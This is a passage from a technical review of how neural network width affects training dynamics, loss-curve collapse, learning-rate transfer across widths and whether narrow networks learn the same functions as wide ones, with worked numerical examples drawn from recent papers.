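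At finite width, the kernel entry that links y to another direction is an average of N random products, with mean zero and variance 1/N. Call this entry ε. In the lazy limit, the error in the other direction follows

dΔ/dt = −2Δ − ε |y| e^(−2t),

with the solution Δ = −ε |y| t e^(−2t). Each of the P − 1 directions therefore has a variance of |y|² t² e^(−4t)/N. The direction of y itself has four times as much, because the variance of its own kernel entry is 4/N. The total is

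((P + 3)/N) · |y|² t² e^(−4t).

For N = 1,000 and t = 1/2, this is 0.1% of the remaining squared error with one example, 2.6% with 100 examples and 25% with 1,000.

Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same order, P/N, when the network learns features, and they give the correction to the average error as 1/N for every P. That correction is too small in the lazy limit, because error that leaks out of the direction y also leaks back through the same entry ε, and ε² doesn't average to zero. Summed over the other P − 1 directions, this makes the average error along y larger than its infinite-width limit by a factor of 1 + (P + 3)t²/(2N). The finite-width bias then contributes as much to the squared error as the initialization variance does, so averaging an ensemble removes only half of the excess.

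The higher terms of the series contain higher powers of P/N, so the series fails when P approaches N. Random matrix theory gives the exact answer for a large lazy network of this kind. When P = N, the leading formula puts the loss at t = 1/2 at 50% above the infinite-width value, and the exact figure is 42%. At t = 2, the formula gives 800% above, and the exact figure is about 1,400%. The leading term no longer describes the loss by then, although the remaining loss is tiny.

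The problem remains in online training. With an unlimited supply of random inputs, the linear network has to learn one coefficient for each of the D input coordinates. The target is one direction in this D-dimensional space, and noise can enter the other D − 1. Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same fluctuations, with a variance of order D/N instead of P/N. Both results depend on data without structure. In photographs, most of the variation lies in relatively few directions, so the number that takes D's place in the variance is probably well below D, but Bordelon and Pehlevan give no formula for that case.

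### Networks sampled after learning

Another way to study large P is to ignore the course of training. Suppose each step of gradient descent also shrinks the weights slightly and adds random noise. After a long time, the weights follow a fixed probability distribution, the posterior in Bayesian terms. It is the initial Gaussian distribution, or prior, multiplied by a factor that favours weights with a low loss. The theory describes networks drawn from the posterior.

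The linear network with one hidden layer again shows what width does. Use the lazy scaling. For given output weights wᵢ, the outputs on the P training inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance Q·C, where C is the infinite-width covariance and

Q = (1/N) Σ wᵢ².

Width enters only through the single number Q. At infinite width Q is 1. At finite width, the requirement that the network fit its targets changes the likely values of Q. Let α = P/N, and let s = yᵀC⁻¹y/P, which measures how large the targets are compared with the outputs of an untrained network. The log-probability of Q, given an exact fit, is

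(N/2)(ln Q − Q) − (P/2) ln Q − Ps/(2Q),

where the first part comes from the prior and the rest from the Gaussian probability of the targets. If N and P are both large, Q sits at the peak, which satisfies

Q² − (1 − α)Q − αs = 0.

For targets with s = 4, this gives:

| P/N | Q | Leading correction only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 31.0 |

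In the proportional limit, P and N grow together at a fixed ratio α. *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Li and Sompolinsky, 2020) solves this limit for linear networks of any depth by averaging over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. The result is again an equation for one number that rescales the kernel. In *Toward Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, a talk on this work, Haim Sompolinsky stresses that the theory assumes nothing about the statistics of the inputs or targets, so it applies to real data.

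When the network fits its targets exactly, multiplying the kernel by the constant Q doesn't change the average prediction on a new input, because Q cancels. Only the spread of predictions around that average grows with Q. This model therefore has initialization variance but no finite-width bias, and averaging many narrow networks would reproduce the infinitely wide one. Vyas and colleagues found the opposite in online training, probably because the Bayesian networks have all finished learning.

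Unchanged average predictions don't mean unchanged features. In the same linear network, the average feature kernel of the sampled networks is, to leading order,

C + (yyᵀ − C)/N.

If C is the identity matrix and every target is +1 or −1, the kernel grows by (P − 1)/N along y and shrinks by 1/N in every other direction. The hidden layer therefore aligns with the task by an amount of order P/N. But s = 1 here, so Q stays at 1 and the distribution of predictions is the same as at infinite width.

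Nonlinear networks with several layers have no exact solution. Li and Sompolinsky extended their equation to ReLU by replacing the linear kernel with the ReLU one, which worked for about a hundred examples and fewer than five layers. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, use a more general approximation. If a layer's activations were Gaussian, its feature kernel would follow a Wishart distribution, which extends the distribution of an average of squared normal variables to matrices. They assume that this remains roughly true for nonlinear neurons. Under this assumption, at most L numbers together rescale the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network with L hidden layers and one output. A network with one hidden layer needs only one number, as in the linear case.

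A convolutional network's kernel is built from comparisons between small patches of two images. Finite width can strengthen some of these comparisons and weaken others, depending on the data. This can change the shape of the kernel and with it the average prediction, which can't happen in a fully connected network with one output under this approximation.

Baglioni and colleagues tested the theory by sampling networks of up to about ten layers, trained on up to about a thousand examples. In their MNIST runs, every layer had 200 neurons. The predicted errors mostly agreed well with the measured ones, even when there were more training examples than neurons per layer. They deviated when the network was deep and the training set was large, and beyond five layers the sampled networks could stay stuck in different states for a long time. Baglioni and colleagues also applied the theory to the μP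 scaling. There, too, test error improved mainly because variance between networks was smaller, rather than because average predictions were better.

That conclusion can't hold for every task. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) sampled ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on sparse parity, where the target depends only on whether the number of set bits among a few particular inputs is even or odd. With 100 examples, none of the neurons had specialized in those bits. With 1,000, a few had specialized strongly while most stayed near their initial state, and the test error dropped sharply. An infinitely wide network with the lazy scaling improves only gradually, because its features never specialize in the relevant bits.

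Göring and colleagues predicted roughly where the change begins using a theory in which each neuron responds to the average of the others. To match how far the error then fell, they also had to include a separate learned weight scale for each input coordinate, because neurons that start slightly better aligned receive larger updates and leave less error for the rest to correct. A few highly specialized neurons make the feature kernel very different from an average of Gaussian terms, so a Wishart approximation would probably not capture them. On such a task, a finite network under the lazy scaling can outperform an infinite one if it has enough data.

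### Learning first and overfitting later

Bayesian theories describe only the end of training. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, followed the whole course of training on a fixed set of noisy examples. Their network has one hidden layer, with output

f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x),

and the target depends on a single direction in the input, plus random noise in the labels. They let N, P and the input dimension D all grow with P/(N·D) fixed, so the number of examples stays proportional to the number of weights. Starting from output weights aᵢ of order 1, they found three stages:

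| Time | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Falls | Falls along with it |
| Between 1 and N | Falls slowly | Roughly constant |
| Order N and later | Goes to zero | Rises |

Early in training, the network finds the relevant direction, and the gap between training and test error is negligible. From a time of order N, it fits the noise. By the end, it has lost the direction it had found, and its test error equals that of a kernel method with fixed features. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning".

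Overfitting takes so long because the output weights must first become large. Each neuron contributes aᵢ/N to the output. The network can't reproduce the noise in one label by giving every neuron's contribution the same sign, because this would also change the output on other inputs. If the contributions have unrelated signs, their sum is only of order a/√N, where a is the typical size of an output weight, so a must grow to about √N before the network can reproduce noise of order 1. Montanari and Urbani found weights of this size at the end of training. A network that starts with output weights this large, as in the lazy scaling, can overfit without this growth.

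In this model, wider networks begin to overfit later. At time t = 1,000, a network with N = 100 would be well into the overfitting stage, while one with N = 10,000 would not have reached it. If we compared only their test errors, the narrow network would seem to have failed to learn the target, although it had learned it and then lost it. But this comparison assumes that the wider network also has a hundred times as many examples. If the dataset stays the same size, the three stages need not shift in this way.

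Montanari and Urbani used DMFT but replaced the error on each example, as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. The results agreed well with simulations of real networks. Montanari and Urbani also proved a lower bound on the time at which overfitting starts. Their full analysis covers targets that depend on one direction and have a linear component along it, which makes the direction easy to find. With several directions, the learning stage itself can take time that grows with log D.

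### Repeated images and wrong labels

Vyas and colleagues tested the effect of repeated data by training μP networks for many passes over CIFAR-200k, a random sample of 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, until the training error was close to zero. The training error did not converge as the width increased, and both the bias and the variance remained visible even at the largest widths. But on test images both nearly disappeared at large widths, so networks that fitted the training set more or less closely did almost equally well on new data.

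The training curves fail to converge partly because Vyas and colleagues compared the errors, which were very small, on a logarithmic axis. On that axis, a small difference in learning speed keeps two curves apart even after the absolute gap between them has almost vanished. A training loss near zero is therefore a poor measure of whether networks of different widths have learned the same function, and the test loss is more informative.

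In a second experiment, Vyas and colleagues made half of the labels noisy in a set of 50,000 images. Test performance now got worse during part of training and later improved again, a pattern known as double descent. Single networks of different widths no longer agreed on test images, and the variance was much larger than with clean labels. After averaging, some narrower networks did better than wider ones.

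A narrow ensemble may do better if the wide networks have fitted more of the wrong labels by that point in training, and fitted them in similar ways, because averaging would then help the wide networks less. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Vyas and colleagues suspect that such reversals happen only with repeated data.

The evidence that wider networks perform better is therefore strongest for μP networks trained on fresh data for the same number of steps. With repeated data and clean labels, widening did not worsen results on test images but eventually stopped improving them. With many wrong labels, the ranking of widths can depend on when training stops and on whether one compares single networks or ensembles.

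### Tasks in sequence

All of these experiments use examples from one distribution throughout training. A network trained on one task and then another often loses accuracy on the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Earlier studies disagreed about whether wider networks forget less. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the disagreement to the strength of feature learning.

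One study split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and trained residual networks on each task in turn for five epochs. It measured forgetting as the relative drop from a task's best accuracy to its accuracy at the end of training, so a fall from 40% to 30% counts as 25% forgetting, while a fall from 100% to 80% counts as 20%. Under the NTK parameterization, wider networks forgot less. Under μP at full feature-learning strength, width made no difference to forgetting, and the curves of the wider networks nearly coincided.

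In the lazy limit one can see why width helps. While the network trains on the second task, its outputs on the first task's examples change only through the kernel entries that link the two tasks. Return to the linear network with orthogonal inputs, and suppose it has already fitted P₁ examples of the first task. The linking entries are zero at infinite width and have variance 1/N otherwise. By the time the network has fitted the second task's targets y₂, its summed squared error on the first task is on average about

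P₁ |y₂|²/(4N).

For 100 examples and N = 1,000, this is 2.5% of |y₂|², and doubling the width halves it. With feature learning, the second task also changes the features that the first task depends on, even in an infinitely wide network.

Graldi and colleagues then used μP and varied the feature-learning strength γ. Up to about γ = 0.1, the features hardly moved, forgetting was low, and wider networks forgot less. Above this threshold, forgetting rose steeply and extra width no longer reduced it. In a smaller experiment, a network with one hidden layer learned 30 MNIST digits and then the same digits with their pixels shuffled. Above the threshold, wider versions of this network forgot more, approaching the infinite-width limit from below. The residual networks showed no such increase, so the effect may be specific to the small model.

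The position of the threshold may also depend on the learning rate, which Graldi and colleagues scaled with γ². According to other work, this scaling is too fast for networks that learn features strongly, and Graldi and colleagues mention it as a possible cause of the steep rise. On both benchmarks, the best average performance over all tasks occurred near γ = 0.1 at every width. The best γ for a wide network could therefore be estimated well from a narrow one, even though the two could forget different amounts.

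Longer training has an effect similar to raising γ. Under the NTK parameterization, features move further in a longer run, and Graldi and colleagues found that forgetting then increased and the advantage of wide networks shrank. Comparing widths after a short run can therefore greatly overstate how much width protects against forgetting in a longer one.

When Graldi and colleagues made tasks more similar by shuffling fewer of the pixels between them, forgetting began only at a larger γ, where feature learning is stronger, and the best γ moved towards 1. The pattern was different on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, when each task contained many classes. Beyond a certain γ, stronger feature learning reduced forgetting, and wider networks forgot less and performed better overall. The features hardly changed after the first task, which suggests that later tasks could reuse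 what the network had already learned.

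## What happens when width and training time grow together?

Developers usually train larger models for longer, and Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't cover this case. If training time grows fast enough with the width N, the network may never come close to its infinite-width limit. Glasgow and Bruna proved a bound that holds at all training times, but it rules this out only for targets that the infinite-width network learns quickly.

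### The order of the limits

A simple formula shows why the order matters. Let t be the number of examples a model has seen and m its number of parameters, which grows as N² at fixed depth. The irreducible loss L₀ is the part that no amount of training or size removes. Suppose that the rest, the reducible loss, is

t^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2)

in suitable units. An infinitely large model has only the first term, so a finite model's reducible loss is 1 + √(t/m) times as large. If m goes to infinity at fixed t, this ratio goes to 1 and size stops mattering. If t goes to infinity at fixed m, the ratio grows without bound. If t and m grow together with t = m, the ratio is 2 at every size. The joint limit therefore exists, but neither of the one-at-a-time limits describes it.

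### Loss curves with one shape

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, looked for a joint limit in experiments. They trained transformers to predict the next pixel in greyscale CIFAR-5m images and the next character in records of chess games. The transformers had three blocks, widths from 768 to 2,048 and about 10 to 80 million parameters. They also trained fully connected networks with seven layers and widths from 384 to 2,048 on a synthetic regression problem. All the networks used μP.

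A model is compute-optimal if no other split between size and training length gives a lower loss for the same computation, which is roughly proportional to m·t. To find the best length t* for each size, Qiu and colleagues trained every model at a constant learning rate, noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of computation, and fitted a power law. They then normalized each loss curve as

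ℓ(x) = (L(x·t*) − L₀) / (L(t*) − L₀),

where x is the fraction of training completed. Every curve ends at ℓ(1) = 1 by construction, but nothing in the definition makes the curves agree earlier. In the experiments they nearly coincided at all sizes, which Qiu and colleagues call collapse. L₀ is itself a fitted number, the constant in a power law for the final losses, and values far from it spoiled the agreement.

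To measure how closely the normalized curves matched, Qiu and colleagues compared the curves' relative spread across all sizes and random seeds with the relative spread of the reducible loss when they retrained one size with different seeds. At a constant learning rate, the two spreads were about equal. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the spread of the normalized curves was smaller than the seed noise for up to the last half of training, an effect they call supercollapse.

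It sounds as if different sizes agreed better than two copies of one model, but the normalization does part of the work. Each curve is divided by the final loss of the same run, and a run that is unlucky halfway through tends to be unlucky at the end as well. If the relative noise at both times has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, dividing leaves noise of

σ√(2(1 − ρ)),

which is 0.45σ for ρ = 0.9. Decaying the learning rate reduces the noise that enters after the halfway point and so raises ρ. Qiu and colleagues point out that dividing by the average final loss instead would bring the spread back to the level of the seed noise.

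### Why the curves collapse

At a constant learning rate, the average loss on CIFAR-5m closely followed

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + m^(−ν)

with constant factors left out. For a fixed product m·t, the loss is lowest when μt^(−μ) = νm^(−ν). With r = ν/μ, the time term at the end of training is then r times the size term, whatever the size, and the normalized curve is

ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1).

The size m cancels. It also cancels if every model trains for, say, three times its compute-optimal length, so collapse requires the balance between the two terms to be constant across sizes but not necessarily optimal.

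In the example with both exponents equal to 1/2, compute-optimal training stops at t = m:

| Time t | Reducible loss, m = 100 | Reducible loss, m = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

At equal times, the smaller model's loss is at first 20% higher than the larger model's, later 33% and finally 50%. Yet a quarter of the way through its own run, each model's loss is 1.5 times its final value. The smaller model's loss falls from 0.30 at that point to 0.20 at the end, and the larger model's falls from 0.15 to 0.10. Loss curves can therefore drift apart at equal times and still collapse onto one curve when time and loss are each divided by their final values.

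This formula gives the same absolute gap between two sizes at every time, so it can't describe the early stretch in which the curves of different widths coincide. Qiu and colleagues left the first billion tokens (here, pixels) out of their fit. The random-feature model of Bordelon and colleagues does include that stretch. In their model, the time and size terms balance when t is proportional to N^b, which is also the crossover time at which the 1/N rule fails. If real networks behave similarly, a compute-optimal run ends near the crossover at every size, and making the model larger does not restore the 1/N rule.

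With a decaying learning rate, the loss no longer follows a sum of power laws. Qiu and colleagues explain the collapse here by treating the loss near the current weights as quadratic. Random batches then raise the loss by about η/4 times the total variance of the gradient, where η is the learning rate. They measured this variance and found that its ratio to the reducible loss depended on the schedule and the fraction of training completed, but hardly on model size. Lowering η therefore multiplies every model's reducible loss by roughly the same factor, so the curves still collapse. With a single fitted coefficient of 0.21, close to the theoretical 1/4, the formula predicted the CIFAR-5m curves for several schedules, model sizes and training lengths.

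Collapse is also easy to break. For chess, the best training length grew as m^1.02. Using m^1.2 instead made the final losses only slightly worse, but the normalized curves shifted visibly with size. In the regression task, giving every width the same learning rate instead of following μP separated the normalized curves even between small networks whose final losses were almost identical, so comparing final losses alone would have missed the difference in training.

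### Larger language models

Qiu and colleagues varied mainly the width, trained without weight decay, and asked for tests at larger scale. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Scaling with Collapse*, using language models with about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They increased width, depth and batch size together, so their results don't isolate the effect of width.

They found that the normalized curves collapse when three things match across sizes. One is the number of training tokens per parameter, and another is the learning rate schedule. The third comes from AdamW, the optimizer they used, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step so that old updates gradually fade. The fraction of the run over which updates persist is

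τ = 1/(ηλT),

where λ is the strength of the shrinking and T the number of steps. In models with 610 million parameters, changing η, λ or the batch size altered the curve in the same way whenever it produced the same τ.

Bergsma and colleagues then trained a family of models called Celerity at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. At 80, the loss curves collapsed tightly. At 20, they deviated slightly early in training, which the researchers attribute to differences in the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. At 234, the larger models departed from the common curve late in training. Their training loss fell too far while their held-out loss stayed in line with projections, so the departure looks like memorization. The published curves of Meta's Llama-2 models do not collapse, and those models differ in both tokens per parameter and τ.

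Another departure from the common curve came from a software fault. The first run of the 1.8-billion-parameter model left the curve at about 60% of training, although its raw loss didn't visibly rise until after 90%. Bergsma and colleagues found a numerical error that occurred only at certain batch sizes, fixed it, and restarted from an earlier point. The run then followed the curve. An unfinished run has no final loss to divide by, so they chose the divisor that best aligned it with the smallest model between 25% and 50% of training. Agreement within that window is therefore weak evidence, but the departure came after it.

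Bergsma and colleagues also normalize the curves differently, dividing the total loss by its final value without first subtracting L₀ as Qiu and colleagues do. The two methods can't both give an exact collapse. Suppose that L₀ is 1.7, that two models finish at losses of 2.5 and 2.0, and that a quarter of the way through training each had 1.5 times its final reducible loss. The curves then agree at that point under Qiu and colleagues' normalization, but the total losses were 2.9 and 2.15, or 1.16 and 1.08 times their final values. Bergsma and colleagues report that their version aligned the curves best. It is unclear why the better choice should differ between the two studies, though dividing by the total loss also compresses the curves and makes disagreements look smaller.

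### One shape is not one function

Models of different sizes that share a common curve make the same relative progress in the same fraction of their training, but they need not compute the same function at matching points. In the table above, the larger model has half the reducible loss of the smaller one at every matching point, and has seen four times as much data. The explanation by Qiu and colleagues uses only the exponents of the loss, so it would hold equally well if the two models had learned different parts of the task.

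The curve also leaves out the final loss, which is what developers most want to know. They have to estimate it from a power law fitted to smaller models or from part of the large run. Bergsma and colleagues used partial runs to choose the weight decay for models of 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters. They aligned these runs with predicted curves and found settings close to the best after 30% and 10% of training.

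### The best learning rate as a second test

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, define three gaps that separate the difference in loss between widths from the cost of reusing a narrow network's learning rate. Let φ_N(η) be the final loss at width N and learning rate η, let η_N be the best learning rate at that width, and let φ_∞ and η_∞ be their infinite-width limits. Then

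a = |φ_N(η_N) − φ_∞(η_∞)|

b = |η_N − η_∞|

c = φ_∞(η_N) − φ_∞(η_∞).

The loss gap a is the difference in loss between the narrow and wide networks when each uses its own best learning rate, and b is the difference between those rates. c is the increase in the wide network's loss when it uses the narrow network's best rate instead of its own.

Near its minimum, a smooth loss curve is approximately a parabola, so c is proportional to b². For example, let

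φ_∞(η) = 2 + (η − 1)²

φ_N(η) = 2 + 1/√N + (η − 1 − 1/√N)².

At N = 10,000, a and b are both 0.01, but c is only 0.0001. Width has raised the whole curve and moved its lowest point sideways by the same amount, but the sideways shift adds almost nothing because the curve is flat there.

Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if c/a goes to zero as N grows. Even when transfer isn't fast, c can't exceed 2a if the two curves differ by at most a at every learning rate, so c shrinks at least as fast as a. Whether c shrinks faster than a determines whether tuning on a small model saves computation. Suppose a and b both fall as 1/N and the computation for a training run grows as N². With the best choice of widths, a hundredfold increase in total computation reduces the excess loss by a factor of 6.3 if one tunes the final model directly, and by 10 if one tunes a smaller model and transfers the result.

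μP does not guarantee fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell whether a random input in 64 dimensions was longer or shorter than the median. The best learning rate kept drifting upwards with width, and b shrank only about as fast as √a, so c shrank no faster than a. In another synthetic task, the best learning rate jumped abruptly at N = 8,192, and the rate found on narrower networks was clearly wrong beyond that point.

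The best learning rate transferred better across widths on ordinary text. In four-layer transformers trained on WikiText-103, the reducible loss fell only as N^(−0.52), yet the best learning rate at N = 128 remained nearly the best up to N = 2,048. Ghosh and colleagues split each layer's updates into directions, ordered by how much each one changed the loss. The top 60 directions accounted for most of the improvement and contributed nearly the same amount at every width. The benefit of width came from the remaining directions, mostly late in training, and their contribution depended little on the learning rate. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that the top directions determine the best rate, though they tested it only qualitatively.

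How much the best learning rate shifts with width depends on the optimizer and on which test examples are measured. It shifted more with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update over more directions. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was stable for the easiest quarter of the test images, which are learned mainly through the top directions, but it fell with width for the hardest 5%.

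### Letting the number of steps grow

All of these comparisons use the same training procedure at every width. Hayou's proof that the best learning rate converges under μP also covers only a fixed number of steps. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) let the number of steps T grow with N in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*.

Their network is linear and has three weight matrices with μP initial values, and only the middle one is trained. The number of examples P and the input dimension stay fixed, and every step uses all the examples and the same learning rate η. Training is then equivalent to linear regression on fixed random features, so the result doesn't cover feature learning. At infinite width, each step multiplies the error in mode j by 1 − ηλⱼ/P, where λⱼ is the jth eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between inputs, divided by the input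 dimension.

In a long run, the mode with the slowest decay dominates the loss. The best learning rate balances the largest eigenvalue λ₁, whose mode overshoots, against the smallest positive eigenvalue λᵣ, whose mode lags behind:

η* = 2P/(λ₁ + λᵣ).

Both modes then shrink by the factor q = (λ₁ − λᵣ)/(λ₁ + λᵣ) per step. Training becomes unstable when the learning rate reaches 2P/λ₁, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue. This complicates Noci and colleagues' explanation of learning rate transfer, because networks of different widths with the same sharpness have the same stability limit but not necessarily the same best learning rate.

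The theorem assumes that the largest and smallest positive eigenvalues are distinct, that neither is repeated, and that the target has a component in both of their modes. If T goes to infinity more slowly than √N, the gaps are of order

a ~ T·q^(2T−1)/√N

b ~ 1/√N

c ~ T²·q^(2T−2)/N,

and c/a is of order T/(q√N), which goes to zero. The condition on T has a simple origin. Finite width changes the decay factor q by about 1/√N, and over T steps this changes q^(2T) by a relative amount of order T/√N. The loss gap is proportional to this amount and the transfer cost to its square, so the cost is relatively small only while T/√N is small. With q = 3/4 and N = 10,000, the ratio T/(q√N) is 0.13 after 10 steps and 1.3 after 100. Doubling the number of steps takes four times the width.

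Sakai and Imaizumi checked the rates in simulations with widths from 256 to about a million, and the fitted exponents were close to the predicted ones. The number of steps rose only from 5 to 16, so the simulations satisfied the theorem's condition by a wide margin at the larger widths.

Real training runs fall far outside the theorem's √N condition. When Qiu and colleagues widened their chess models at fixed depth and batch size, the number of steps T grew roughly as N². In the Celerity runs at 20 tokens per parameter, the batch size also grew, and the steps increased from about 4,200 to 14,200 as the width increased from 640 to 2,048. This is a factor of about 3.4, roughly in proportion to N, while √N growth would have allowed a factor of only 1.8. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so transfer may still be fast when T grows more quickly, but nobody has proved this for the network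 that Sakai and Imaizumi studied.

*Fast Learning Rate Transfer for Gradient Descent in Sketched Linear Regression*, by Bietti, Ghosh and colleagues, studies a related linear model that allows more realistic data. The model's width is its number of features. According to Sakai and Imaizumi, that work also establishes fast transfer for growing T, with eigenvalues that accumulate at zero and a best learning rate that approaches the stability limit. How fast T can grow depends on the eigenvalues, so the √N condition does not hold in general.

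Sakai and Imaizumi also give a case in which transfer is not fast even at fixed T. If all the positive eigenvalues are equal, one learning rate removes the whole error in a single step at infinite width, and a and c both fall as N^(−T). The ratio c/a doesn't go to zero, but the extra loss from transferring the learning rate still vanishes quickly, so slow transfer in this sense can be harmless. The example also weakens the explanation based on top directions, because a single direction accounts for the entire change in loss at every step in this network, whether transfer is fast or not.

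In all of these theorems, the narrow and wide networks train for the same number of steps. Someone who tunes a small model before a long run usually trains the small one for less time, which adds another mismatch. In Sakai and Imaizumi's simulated example, with eigenvalues 7, 4, 2 and 1, the best infinite-width learning rate is about 0.96 for 10 steps and 0.98 for 20. Using the first rate for 20 steps leaves about 14% more loss than using the second, even though the width hasn't changed. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats training length as a separate quantity to adjust for, alongside width, depth and batch size.

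## Does a narrow network learn the same things later, or different things?

A narrow network that lags behind a wide one may be learning the same function more slowly, may never learn part of it, or may settle on a different rule that fits the training data equally well. Comparing loss curves isn't enough to distinguish these cases. If both losses fall steadily, then for every time t in the narrow network's training, the wide network had the same loss at some time s. Plotting the narrow network's loss against s instead of t makes the two curves coincide, whatever the networks have learned.

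If s is a constant fraction of t, as Bordelon and Pehlevan found for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it is more plausible that the narrow network learns the same things later. But networks with equal losses can still make different predictions.

### Comparing predictions at equal loss

A better test compares the two networks' predictions at the times when their losses are equal. With the squared error, let both have loss L on the test inputs, and let ρ be the average product of their errors divided by L. The mean squared distance between their predictions is then

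D = 2L(1 − ρ).

If the narrow network learns the same things as the wide one, only later, ρ is close to 1 and D is close to zero. Suppose instead that the target has two parts, each with half the power. The wide network has removed half the squared error in each part, while the narrow one has learned the first part completely and the second not at all. Both networks have a loss of 0.5, but ρ is 0.71 and D is 0.29.

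Random starts also make networks of the same width disagree, so the comparison should use the average predictions of an ensemble at each width.

| What the narrow network does | Predictions at equal loss | After much longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the same function later | Agree | It catches up |
| Never learns part of the function | Differ, with the narrow network's errors concentrated in the missing part | Its loss levels off above the wide network's |
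| Settles on a different rule | May agree on ordinary test inputs but differ where the rules disagree | The difference remains |

A finite training run can't prove that a network will never learn something, because a very slow mode looks the same as a missing one. Ordinary test data also can't show that a narrow and a wide network learned different rules if both rules give the right answers on that data.

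The closest evidence on width alone comes from Vyas and colleagues, who found that the predictions of narrow and wide networks agree early in training. They compared the networks at equal times, so their results don't show whether the later disagreement would disappear at equal loss.

### The same order in language models

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared six of Meta's OPT models at equal loss. The models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and share the same training data. The paper tracked the perplexity of individual tokens (pieces of text) during training and plotted it against each model's overall perplexity on held-out text. The curves for different sizes largely overlapped. Tokens that had stopped improving in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after 10% of training had also stopped improving in larger models,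 while tokens that had stopped improving in the largest model were still improving in smaller ones. Average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks also depended on perplexity and hardly on size.

This is consistent with a delay, with one exception. Xia and her co-authors searched for text that small models predict better than large ones. They found none by replacing words at random or by using wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They then generated text by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from those of the 125-million-parameter model at every step. The results were grammatical but made little sense. During training, the perplexity of these texts fell in the smallest model, but in the 1.3-billion-parameter model it fell and then rose.

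The smallest model therefore seems to have stopped at a stage that larger models pass through. The same ordering held for intermediate sizes that weren't used to generate the text, and for GPT-Neo, a separate family trained on other data. This suggests that the ordering doesn't come only from the search, which was bound to find some text on which the two models disagreed. The smallest model might still have passed this stage with more training.

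Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the models went through the same phases in training. Their predictions first followed the frequencies of single words, then those of progressively longer word sequences. These frequencies and the similarity of a word's meaning to its context explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word-level behaviour. Models in the same phase can still make different predictions about rarer patterns. Neither study isolates the effect of width, and the OPT models also differed in batch size and number of training steps.

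### Equal accuracy with different features

Networks with matching outputs can also have different internal representations. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, trained networks of different widths to the same test accuracy and found that the hidden layers of wide networks contained more information about the inputs. When they retrained only the last layer on a new task, wider networks did significantly better. Part of this advantage may come from the last layer having more features to use, rather than better ones.

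Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, compared ResNets with similar accuracy on ImageNet. Wide networks were slightly better at recognizing scenes, and deep networks were slightly better at recognizing consumer goods. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore learn different functions, but this comparison was between wide and deep networks, not wide and narrow ones.

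They also compared hidden layers across widths. In wider networks, a long run of consecutive layers had nearly identical representations, because each layer passed on a single dominant direction from the previous one. That direction was specific to each trained network, while the features in other layers were often similar across widths and depths. With less training data, the same pattern appeared in narrower networks, so it depends on the network's size relative to the dataset. Some differences between the features of narrow and wide networks may therefore shrink when data are plentiful.

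### Do training examples have the same influence?

If two networks have learned the same things, changing the training data should change their predictions in similar ways. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this with ResNets of many widths on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. At each width, they estimated how much every training example raises or lowers the loss on a given test image. Adding up these influences over a subset of the training data predicts the loss of a network trained on that subset. They then trained the largest network on random subsets and calculated the rank correlation between its actual losses and the predictions from each width. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation.

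On ImageNet, the score fell from 0.21 to 0.19 at worst, even when the influences came from networks 1,000 times smaller than the largest. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when they were more than 1,000 times smaller. Khaddaj and his co-authors describe the ImageNet networks as spanning a factor of 10,000 in width, but this can't be literally true. The number of parameters grows as the square of the width, so a network 10,000 times narrower than one with 10⁸ parameters would have about one parameter. They plot the scores against compute, which also grows roughly as the square of the width, so a factor of 1,000 in compute is a factor of about 32 in width.

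They caution that all the correlations are small, partly because methods for estimating influence are imperfect and partly because retraining a network on the same data gives a different result each time. A rank correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks. Two sets of influences could each correlate at 0.2 with the large network's losses and still be unrelated to each other. The examples they display are more reassuring, because mostly the same training images appear as the most helpful and most harmful at every network size.

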